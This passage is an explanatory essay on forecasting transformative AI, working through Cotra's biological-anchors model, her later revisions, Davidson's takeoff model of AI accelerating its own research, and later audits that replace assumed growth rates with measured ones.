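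R ÷ A(t) ≤ S(t) × C(t)

- R is the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms.
- A(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced that requirement since 2020.
- S(t) is the most that any project will spend on the run, in 2020 dollars.
- C(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.

For the medium-horizon anchor, R is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and the requirement halves every two years until it has fallen by a factor of a thousand. By 2025 it is 5.3 × 10^33 FLOP. A billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP that year, so the largest project falls short by a factor of about 13 million.

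Together, the three trends shrink this shortfall by a factor of 2.6 each year. It would disappear in about 2042 if they all continued, but two of them reach their ceilings first. Better algorithms stop lowering the requirement in 2040, when it is 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of American GDP in about 2042, assuming GDP was $21 trillion in 2020, and can then grow only as fast as the economy. In 2043 the largest project could buy 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, slightly less than required. In 2044 it could spend $427 billion at 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, which would buy 3.3 × 10^31 FLOP, slightly more than required.

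The same calculation for the other anchors gives these dates:

| Anchor | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest possible reduction | Crossing year, by hand | Running total of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2028 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 times | 2036 | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2043 | 35% |
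| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2044 | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2063 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2078 | 90% |

The crossing years come from a hand calculation that uses Cotra's requirements, rates and ceilings. They are probably several years too early, because the calculation lets each trend run at full speed until it hits its ceiling, while her curves slow down beforehand. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* breaks down thirty years of growth under the evolution anchor into factors of about 10^3.5 from algorithms, 10^3.5 from cheaper computation and 10^6 from larger budgets, the last mostly because of the jump to $1 billion by 2025. Without the slowdown, fifteen halvings would have given about 10^4.5 from algorithms, ten times as much.

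The gaps between the dates also show why the forecast has such a long tail. The computation required for the short and medium horizons differs by a factor of 3,000 in 2020, but the two become affordable only eight years apart because all three trends continue for most of that time. After the early 2040s, nearly all the growth comes from cheaper hardware, and the amount of computation the largest project can buy grows by about 36% a year. The next factor of 3,000, between the medium and long horizons, therefore takes nineteen years, even though the long-horizon anchor has more room for better algorithms.

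### From six dates to one distribution

Each anchor is a wide distribution, and the table uses only its median. When the budget reaches the medium-horizon median in 2044, there is still an even chance that the requirement under that hypothesis is higher, so the anchor has added only 15 of its 30 percentage points to the chance that the training run is affordable. If each anchor were a single exact number, it would add its full weight in the year the budget reached it, and the total would reach 65% in 2044.

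Cotra does this for every anchor and every year. She takes the probability that the anchor's requirement is within the budget, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results:

P(affordable by year t) = sum over anchors of weight × P(R ≤ A(t) × S(t) × C(t))

This produces the probabilities given earlier: about 8% for 2030, 17% for 2036, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. Cotra rounds the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Part of the remaining 22% is the weight she gives to none of the anchors being enough. The rest comes mainly from the upper ends of the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which are still too expensive at the end of the century.

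She also varied the assumptions. The earliest median she considered plausible was 2040, and the latest was 2080.

The choice of weights affects the early years most. Cotra told Filan that she first weighted all six anchors equally, then tried equal weights on only the three neural-network anchors. Both versions gave about the same probability for the next thirty years as her final one, but she agreed that the six-anchor version looked quite different over the next five or ten. Equal weights would raise the lifetime anchor from 5% to 17%, and the table shows its computation becoming affordable in 2028. She trusted the median more than any other output of the report, but the early years mattered more to Open Philanthropy, and those probabilities rest largely on her judgement that the routes needing little computation were unlikely.

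Other people have used her method and reached very different dates. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that soon after she published her spreadsheet, he changed each parameter to what he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. He argued that if the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people are probably starting with an intuition and looking for parameters that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that they still play a central part. The spreadsheet does help two people with different dates find which input they disagree about, but it does not make either date more likely to be right.

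### What the probability refers to

The 47% estimate for 2050 is therefore the chance that some project could pay for the training run by then, not the chance that TAI will exist or that anyone could afford to run a million copies of it.

Cotra used the date when the training run becomes affordable as a proxy for when TAI arrives. She expected any resulting error to be smaller than the model's existing uncertainty, since its estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude. A shortage of data could delay TAI after the training run becomes affordable. A commenter on the *Two year update* cites an estimate that 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text are publicly available, and takes Cotra's median model to need 22 trillion data points. Her formula with her central constants, worked through in the previous section, requires about thirty times as many data points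 as the commenter's figure. Audio, video and text written by other models could fill some of the gap.

Engineering may also take time. Problems with reliability tend to appear only once people try to build a specific system, and the scaling laws might stop holding at larger sizes. Filan pointed out that a project has to finish the computation as well as pay for it. A machine that does 10^20 FLOP/s would need about three centuries to do 10^30 FLOP. Cotra answered that developers can do much of the work in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, they can often process 100,000 at a time and take only 1,000 steps in sequence. She was less sure this would work for the evolution anchor or the long horizons. If every step included a subjective year of experience, a thousand steps would take a thousand years unless the model ran much faster than a person.

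Her model also leaves out wars, regulation and anything else outside the field that might stop AI research. One commenter on her update argues that this omission could matter more than everything she included. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control, so if computation is the main constraint, a determined government could intervene there. A delay of twenty years would make every forecast that assumed normal progress inaccurate. Another commenter doubts that governments would act in time, because people tend to play down each new ability until it is too late.

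AI could also arrive sooner, by a cheaper route than the training run in Cotra's model. Developers might combine specialised systems, or build a model that changes the world by being far better than people at some tasks, even though it is worse at others. Cotra's ceilings on hardware and algorithmic progress may be too strict in the long run, since that progress would more likely slow down than stop.

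Cotra thinks that the reasons for delay matter more in the early years, when researchers have had little time to find a cheaper route to TAI, and that the reasons for an earlier arrival matter more later. The model's probabilities would then be too high for the 2020s and too low for the second half of the century. She guessed that the two effects roughly cancel around 2050, so she kept that year as her median for TAI itself.

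### Cotra's later dates

In 2020, Cotra gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. In 2022, she moved these dates earlier, giving it 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These are her personal probabilities that TAI will have arrived, which are a different kind of estimate from her model's output.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. She had previously pictured one that could do almost any remote job, particularly scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the resulting systems could help build the more capable model. If researchers would otherwise need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to one year.

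This weakened her main argument for long training horizons, which was that the model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train that ability with little computation. But a model that writes code may not need it, because its work is similar to its training examples and there is a vast amount of existing code to learn from. She also gave significant weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second, whereas the average in her short-horizon anchor had been about 32 seconds.

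She had also underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the hand calculation, correcting that error alone moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2044 to 2040. Some smaller updates also suggested an earlier date. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

Other evidence made Cotra's dates somewhat later. She had expected companies to find more commercial uses for language models by 2022, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. The Chinchilla results also implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. One commenter objected that the older training recipe still works, so discovering a better one cannot make AI harder to build. Cotra's reasoning depends on fixing the model's size in advance, based on the size of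 the brain. If the goal is a certain level of performance at any size, Chinchilla lets developers reach it with less compute, which should bring the date forward. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of the method, since developers don't have to build a brain-sized model.

Several readers questioned the shape of her new curve, which rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that some of the numbers would shift if she thought about them more, but she was not sure that the uneven shape was a bad sign. Spending on training was growing quickly in 2022 because it had started from a low level. If it reached tens of billions of dollars without producing TAI, developers would find it hard to keep increasing it at that pace, and the chance of success in each further year would rise more slowly. The ceilings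 in her model have the same effect. But she placed the slowdown somewhere in the 2040s or 2050s. One reader answered that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that doubt about its timing should give a smoother curve.

She also acknowledged pressures that could bias her judgement. A large change to her forecast would make her earlier report look worse, which gave her a reason to change it too little. Most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early. She expected her estimates to keep changing.

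In a later comment she put the 25% date at about 2028 and the median at 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% for 2028 and 9% to 11% for 2031 and 2032, so her probabilities for those years had risen roughly fivefold. The comparison is loose. The later dates are for a considerably weaker milestone than TAI, but they are for building such a system, which takes longer than becoming able to afford it.

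In 2026, Cotra judged that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is close to what she had decided in 2022 would be enough. METR estimates a doubling of speed at Anthropic, which is still far from the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's example.

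## Adding the effect of AI on its own development

In Cotra's calculation, computation gets cheaper and algorithms get better at rates she fixed in advance. AI's work before the target date doesn't change those rates, although by 2022 she thought that AI able to do machine-learning research could shorten the wait considerably. Davidson modeled this effect in 2023. He kept her estimates of the computation required, with small adjustments, but replaced her trends with a simple model of an economy in which people and AI systems do research that produces better AI, which then takes over more of the research.

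Davidson calls this the Full Takeoff Model. Takeoff means the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driving, and that at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

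### Progress that depends on research

Hardware and software improve in this model only because someone does research on them. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists developed to explain why many fields need more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = I^λ × A^φ

- A is the level of technology. For hardware it is the FLOP that a dollar buys, and for software it is how many FLOP with 2020 algorithms one FLOP is now worth.
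- dA/dt is the amount by which the technology improves in a year.
- I is the research done that year, in researchers or in dollars after inflation.
- λ describes how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the one before.

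In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the same idea more simply. Each time the total research ever done in a field doubles, after allowing for duplicated work, the technology doubles r times, where r = 1 ÷ (1 − φ).

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP that a dollar buys on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, grew by about 28% a year, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year. This gives an r of 5.2 for hardware. Before 2008, r was higher, at about 7, and Davidson assumes it will fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

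The evidence for software is much weaker. Davidson uses the same image-recognition measurements as Cotra, which imply that algorithms improved by 52% a year, and a rough estimate that spending on computer-vision research grew by 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 2.5. He halves this to 1.25 because, like Cotra, he expects slower progress on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. He treats anything from 0.8 to 5 as possible.

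Each doubling of the technology takes 14% more work than the previous one if r is 5.2, and 74% more if r is 1.25.

Davidson also assumes that research spending will grow faster once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, because governments and investors will then "wake up" to its value. Annual growth in spending rises from about 4% to 17% for hardware research, and from about 20% to 25% for software research. He based the hardware figure partly on American spending on defence research, which grew by 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and on research spending at the chip designer Nvidia, which grew by 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. He describes estimates of this kind as wild guesses that draw on weakly relevant data.

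The extra money speeds up hardware progress only gradually, because that progress depends on the total of all past research, and one year's spending adds little to the total. The faster growth in spending would take more than ten years to have its full effect.

### Automating part of the research

The second change concerns who does the work. Davidson divides research into many tasks and lets AI take over a growing fraction of them, f. In the simplest version, the year's input to software research is:

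I = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute that AI systems use for research. Research depends only on L when f is 0 and only on C when f is 1. For values in between, the growth rate of research is a weighted average of the growth rates of L and C. If L grows by 25% a year and C by 100%, AI contributes more to the growth than people do once it has taken over about a quarter of the tasks.

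This simple version makes it too easy to compensate for tasks that AI can't do. In the full model, those tasks limit total output. If AI automates a fraction x of the work, people can move to what remains, so total output rises to at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) times its previous level. AI can then do much more of the automated work than people did, but the extra work becomes less and less useful while the remaining tasks lag behind. At the bottleneck strength Davidson considers most likely, total output can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3 times its previous level.

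| Share of tasks that AI automates | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Research requires inputs other than cognitive work. Hardware researchers need laboratories and equipment, which account for 30% of the input in Davidson's model, and software researchers need computers to run experiments.

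The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. Davidson's median estimate is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, because he considers his target harder to reach. He estimates that AI able to do 20% of these tasks would take 10^32 FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between his two requirements, which is 10,000.

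Davidson interpolates the effective compute needed to automate between 20% and 100% of tasks, using what he calls a "pretty hacky method". If the tasks were spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in effective compute would add 20 percentage points, so AI could do 40% of tasks at 10^33 FLOP and 60% at 10^34. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Full automation requires enough computers to run the AI as well as to train it, but in his simulations the need for computers to run it rarely causes the delay.

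### One year of the loop

The model repeats the same calculation at each time step. We can work through a simplified version by hand using Davidson's central values, assuming an even spread of tasks and the smallest increase in output that automation can produce. Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10^33 effective FLOP, and AI can do the same share of research tasks as of other tasks.

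1. AI can do 40% of the cognitive tasks in research. Researchers concentrate on the other 60%, so a year of their work achieves 1.67 times as much as it would without AI.
2. Let all past software research count as 100 units. People alone would add 25 units this year, and with AI they add about 42. Software becomes 1.55 times as efficient instead of 1.32 times.
3. Let all past hardware research also count as 100 units. People alone would add 5 units. AI raises this to about 7, because it speeds up only the 70% of the work that is cognitive. A dollar buys 1.43 times as many FLOP instead of 1.29 times.
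4. Growing chip production lets the largest project spend 1.25 times as much on computation. If AI also raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, the project can spend 1.30 times as much.
5. The next training run is larger by the product of these three factors.

| | Without help from AI | With help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.32 times | 1.55 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.29 times | 1.43 times |
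| Spending on the largest run | 1.25 times | 1.30 times |
| Effective compute in the largest run | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |

At the end of the year, the largest run uses 2.9 × 10^33 effective FLOP and AI can do about 49% of the tasks. Researchers can then focus on the other 51%, which nearly doubles what they achieve, and progress speeds up again the following year.

The hand calculation leaves out two important things. AI systems soon outnumber the people who used to do the automated tasks, and at the upper limit of Davidson's formula, software would have improved 2.6 times in the same year. A project can also at first raise its spending much faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In the other direction, a better chip design doesn't help until factories make the new chips, while better software works on existing machines immediately.

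With Davidson's best guesses, the full simulation takes about twelve years to get from 20% to 100% of tasks if AI does none of the research. AI help shortens this to about five years.

Once AI can do all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Suppose 1,000 of them take a year to double the total amount of software research done so far. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If software has more than doubled in the meantime, more than 2,000 AI researchers are available and they finish in under a year. If it has less than doubled, they take longer. Progress therefore speeds up without new chips if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson's estimate of 1.25 is slightly above 1, and his range includes values below 1.

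This acceleration would eventually stop. Forethought, a research organisation that has since studied the software loop, assumes that returns get worse as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of computation can do. Davidson still expects it to take less than a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every cognitive task.

### The dates that come out

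Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. He then repeated this with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, for readers who think human-level AI needs much less computation.

| Chance that AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
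| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

The median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the one Davidson gets from Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. The exact year isn't very stable. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the online version, gives a median of 2045 instead, and a median takeoff of 3.6 years rather than the report's 2.9.

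The forecast still depends more on how much computation human-level AI requires than on AI's help with research. With the requirement fixed at 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's best guess is 2044, and Cotra's method gives 2050. Davidson attributes about six years of change to AI's help and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes make the date slightly later. Someone who thought AI's help would have no effect would therefore move Davidson's best guess to around 2050. Lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP makes the date ten years earlier.

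The loop has a larger effect on how quickly AI improves near the end. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives his own probabilities, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. These allow for some things the model leaves out.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks, if the requirement is about 10^31 FLOP | Tasks in AI research only |
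|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

He also gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than three months, an estimate he considers especially uncertain. Takeoff is slower when measured on research tasks alone, because AI reaches 20% of them earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already be able to do 40% of tasks in AI research.

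A lower requirement shortens takeoff in two ways. It limits how large the gap can be, since AI that does a fifth of all tasks has to be harder to train than existing AI. It also means that AI becomes useful while training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so a project can cross much of the gap just by buying or renting more chips.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but makes full automation arrive sooner. This is because AI that can do 20% of tasks is then easier to build, so it starts helping with research earlier.

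Developers may also be able to skip part of the training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. If AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, his best-guess date moves about another five years earlier. Developers have since moved towards having AI think for longer.

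Davidson's ten-year estimate for deployment is for the time firms would take to go from actually using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth noticeably, workers and organisations that AI would replace will resist it, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even when they have good evidence that the AI is safe. The delay could be shorter if AI companies keep their best systems for their own research and release them only once they are superhuman. He also expects far less delay inside AI research, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to persuade.

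### A small gap or a large one

The factor of 10,000 is one of Davidson's least certain inputs. He thinks anything from 10 to 100 million is plausible, and the arguments for small and large values depend on quite different views of intelligence.

One argument for a small gap compares people with chimpanzees. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet perhaps no chimpanzee could do a fifth of human cognitive work, even if breeders had selected for it. A model three times larger needs about ten times as much computation to train, so the gap might be only one order of magnitude.

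Differences in brain size among humans suggest something similar. Studies associate a 10% larger brain with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" by his own admission, to a brain ten times larger and gets about 110 extra points. He thinks that gap could separate someone who can do very little paid work from someone who can do nearly all of it. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation, or two orders of magnitude.

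The most practical argument is that it's hard to automate part of a job. An AI system may be able to write a presentation from a plan, but someone still has to produce the plan in a form it can use. Davidson imagines that there are 100 basic tasks, that every job requires 90 of them, and that firms can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI would be of little use for a long time, and would then become able to do almost all jobs at about the same time. Firms normally reorganise work to avoid this problem, but that takes years they wouldn't have in a fast takeoff.

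Those who expect a large gap point to how uneven AI's abilities are. AI does well where there is plenty of data, where memory and constant attention help, or where an answer is easy to check. These advantages could let it do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson compares this with 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest.

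Extrapolations of language models' test scores support this view. They suggested that models would solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Training horizons could widen the gap further. If feedback after ten seconds is enough to train AI for a fifth of tasks, but the rest require feedback after a month, the horizons alone differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

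The arguments from brains are weaker because they treat intelligence as a single scale, and AI hasn't developed that way. Davidson acknowledges that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, whereas calculators do it easily. When Hong tested models on ordinary tasks at Epoch AI, even those leading the organisation's capabilities index fell short of its standard for an employee. This unevenness suggests a large gap, although the last stage could still be fast because it is difficult to automate only part of a job.

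The gap also depends on the total requirement. Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10^30 FLOP, and rises to five or six if it needs 10^38 FLOP or more.

### What could slow the loop

The most serious objection is that the tasks AI can't do limit the pace of research. Under Davidson's own formula, automating half the tasks gives at most an eightfold increase, however many copies of the AI are at work. He guesses that even if AI automated every cognitive task and the number of copies were unlimited, hardware research would speed up by about 100 times before it ran out of equipment. He bases his estimate of how strong these bottlenecks are on evidence that he considers only weakly relevant.

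Davidson has since returned to the question with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. A real economy can't grow infinitely fast, but the result shows how strongly the feedback loops reinforce each other in their equations.

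This answer is convincing for tasks that AI is merely slow to learn, but less so for experiments, because a test that needs a thousand chips for a month needs them no matter who designed it. Davidson accepts that limited computing power for experiments could slow software research, but he still expects superintelligence within a year of human-level AI.

Another objection is that more researchers don't produce proportionally more progress. As Davidson puts it, "nine mothers can't make a baby in one month". New staff may also take years to become useful, especially in hardware. He replies that historical data already reflect the duplicated work. The data measure r multiplied by λ, so anyone who believes that research is hard to do in parallel must also believe that its returns are otherwise better than they look. This reply works if future growth resembles past growth, but a sudden jump to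 millions of AI researchers could create much more duplication than a field that grew by 20% a year. AI researchers could also think faster than people, which would avoid part of the problem.

The supply of chips is harder to speed up. A chip factory takes two to five years to build. Countries in the Second World War expanded munitions production by 20% to 45% a year, but munitions have much simpler supply chains. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips, increased its revenue by 14% a year between 2011 and 2021. Davidson guesses from these comparisons that world spending on AI computation could grow by 22% a year, doubling about every three years. *GATE* (2025), a related model of AI automation, makes it costly to expand chip production and other capital quickly.

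Davidson's shortest takeoffs hardly depend on new factories, because one project can take over a larger share of existing chips. In 2022 he thought this could make the largest training run 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, but he expected ordinary growth in spending to reduce that factor to between 10 and 100 by 2030. The very large training budgets of the 2020s therefore bring human-level AI closer but leave less room for a sudden jump once it is near.

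The model also leaves out data, treats companies' willingness to invest as given, and assumes that researchers can move to new tasks immediately. Davidson allows for these simplifications by generally lengthening takeoff by about 30%. But he also adds about ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year, mainly because progress might come in a jump that no smooth model can represent.

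### Evidence that the loop has begun

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, and each person produces about eight times as much code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's AI spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

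Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If writing code were all of research, automating 80% of it would make research at least five times faster by Davidson's formula. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which in the formula corresponds to AI automating between 21% and 50% of research tasks. The two estimates are compatible if coding is only part of the job, or if people still spend a lot of time checking what Claude writes.

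Davidson expected a speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times by the point when AI could readily automate 20% of the whole economy. METR's central estimate is already above that range, although its uncertainty range starts at 1.3. AI probably can't add $10 trillion a year to the world economy yet, so the more likely explanation is that AI research is considerably easier to automate than most other work.

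A faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computation stopped growing. Their condition for this is:

φ + a × b > 1

- φ has the same meaning as in Davidson's equation, the effect of past progress on new progress.
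- a is the percentage by which yearly improvements in algorithms increase when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- b is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

The product a × b measures the loop through AI itself. Without that loop, φ would have to exceed 1 for the inequality to hold, and in fields from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below that. Davidson's condition for the software loop, r × λ > 1, is the special case in which AI does all the research and its workforce grows in step with software, so that a equals λ and b equals 1.

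To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The estimate suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started, but the margin is too small to be reassuring. The effect of each point seems to be growing, and the calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a loop below the threshold can speed up progress and make human-level AI arrive sooner while companies keep adding chips and staff.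 In Davidson's simulations, this happens long before AI can do all the research.

It also matters which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become very good at narrow tasks and appear to accelerate its own development without getting much closer to doing every cognitive task. Naam also finds a gap between benchmarks and real research in data from OpenAI and Google. If that gap keeps widening, each further point on an index built from benchmarks may help researchers less than the last, which is the opposite of the trend that Cunningham and colleagues report. The companies could help resolve this by publishing what share of their technical advances AI produces.

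*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI to its own development with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection leads to more than one other. We can't tell which is greater from the pace of progress alone, because improvements can begin to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons, such as larger budgets, while the feedback is still too weak to sustain it.

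## Replacing assumed inputs with measured ones

Cotra fixed her growth rates in 2020, and Davidson published his in 2023. Since then, companies have trained much larger models, and researchers have measured how quickly budgets grew and chips and algorithms improved. To audit a compute model, a forecaster writes each input as a yearly multiple (1.4 means growth of 40% a year), then replaces the inputs with measured values one at a time to see how far each change moves the forecast date.

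John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) replaces assumed inputs in Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI. The table adds Cotra's rates for the years after 2025. Some entries come from simple arithmetic on the stated inputs.

| Yearly multiple | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's online model | Measured, as Crox reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
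| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Computation in the largest run | 1.9 | about 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | about 2.5 | about 12 |

Alexander's summary of the same audit, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives nearly the same measured total but a different assumed one. He reports that Cotra and Davidson assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, while the measured growth was 10.7 times a year, from factors of 3.6 for computation and 3.0 for algorithms.

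Part of the difference may come from the choice of years. Cotra's path to $1 billion by 2025 implied that spending would roughly triple every year until then, and she assumed it would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year afterwards. Comparing the later rate with data from before 2025 makes her look far too cautious about budgets, although her forecast for those years was slightly too high.

Alexander also lists an input that Cotra and Davidson both left out, the length of training runs. It belongs on the list if "spending" means the price of the chips, because a project that trains for six months instead of three gets twice the computation from the same purchase. But if "spending" means the cost of the run itself, as in Cotra's model, a longer run already costs more, so adding its length would count the same growth twice.

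### What the error is worth in years

Cotra's median requirement was eleven or twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to cross twelve is:

Years = 12 ÷ log10(g)

Growth of 3.6 times a year reaches the crossing in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year reaches it in 11.7. If the count starts in 2020, the crossing moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Crox's own two totals make the error look larger, because growth of 2.5 times a year takes 30 years and growth of 12 times a year takes 11.

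Underestimating algorithmic progress is the largest single error on either set of figures. Measured in orders of magnitude, it accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's totals and a little over half in Crox's. Alexander is right that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast close to present-day ones. In Davidson's online model, however, the growth of physical computation was also about half what it should have been.

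### One study of image classifiers

Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, but lengthened its 16-month halving time to between two and three and a half years. Her other evidence was similar to the study's figure. The time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. The rate Crox uses, a threefold improvement each year, is equivalent to a halving every seven and a half months.

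Her downward adjustment therefore explains only part of the error. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, Alexander's 21.6 years would have become 18. Raising only the rate of algorithmic progress, to threefold a year, would have cut the 21.6 years to 13.

The rest comes from the study's choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the result depends heavily on which level of performance researchers pick. An easy level makes better algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with modest extra computation. But at a hard level the old method might need an enormous amount, so nearly all the credit goes to the new algorithm. AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019. Epoch AI reports that when Erdil and Besiroglu measured computer vision again in 2022, they found gains of about 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80%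 range of roughly 1.8 to 6 times.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this in an early critique, but almost as an aside. His main complaint was that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about which input mattered but right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

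Hobbhahn came closer. He had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she used single values for the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The three rates above lead to crossings 13, 18 and 21.6 years after 2020, and a model that allowed for all of them would have given more probability to the early 2030s. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her published curve put less than 10% on dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical.

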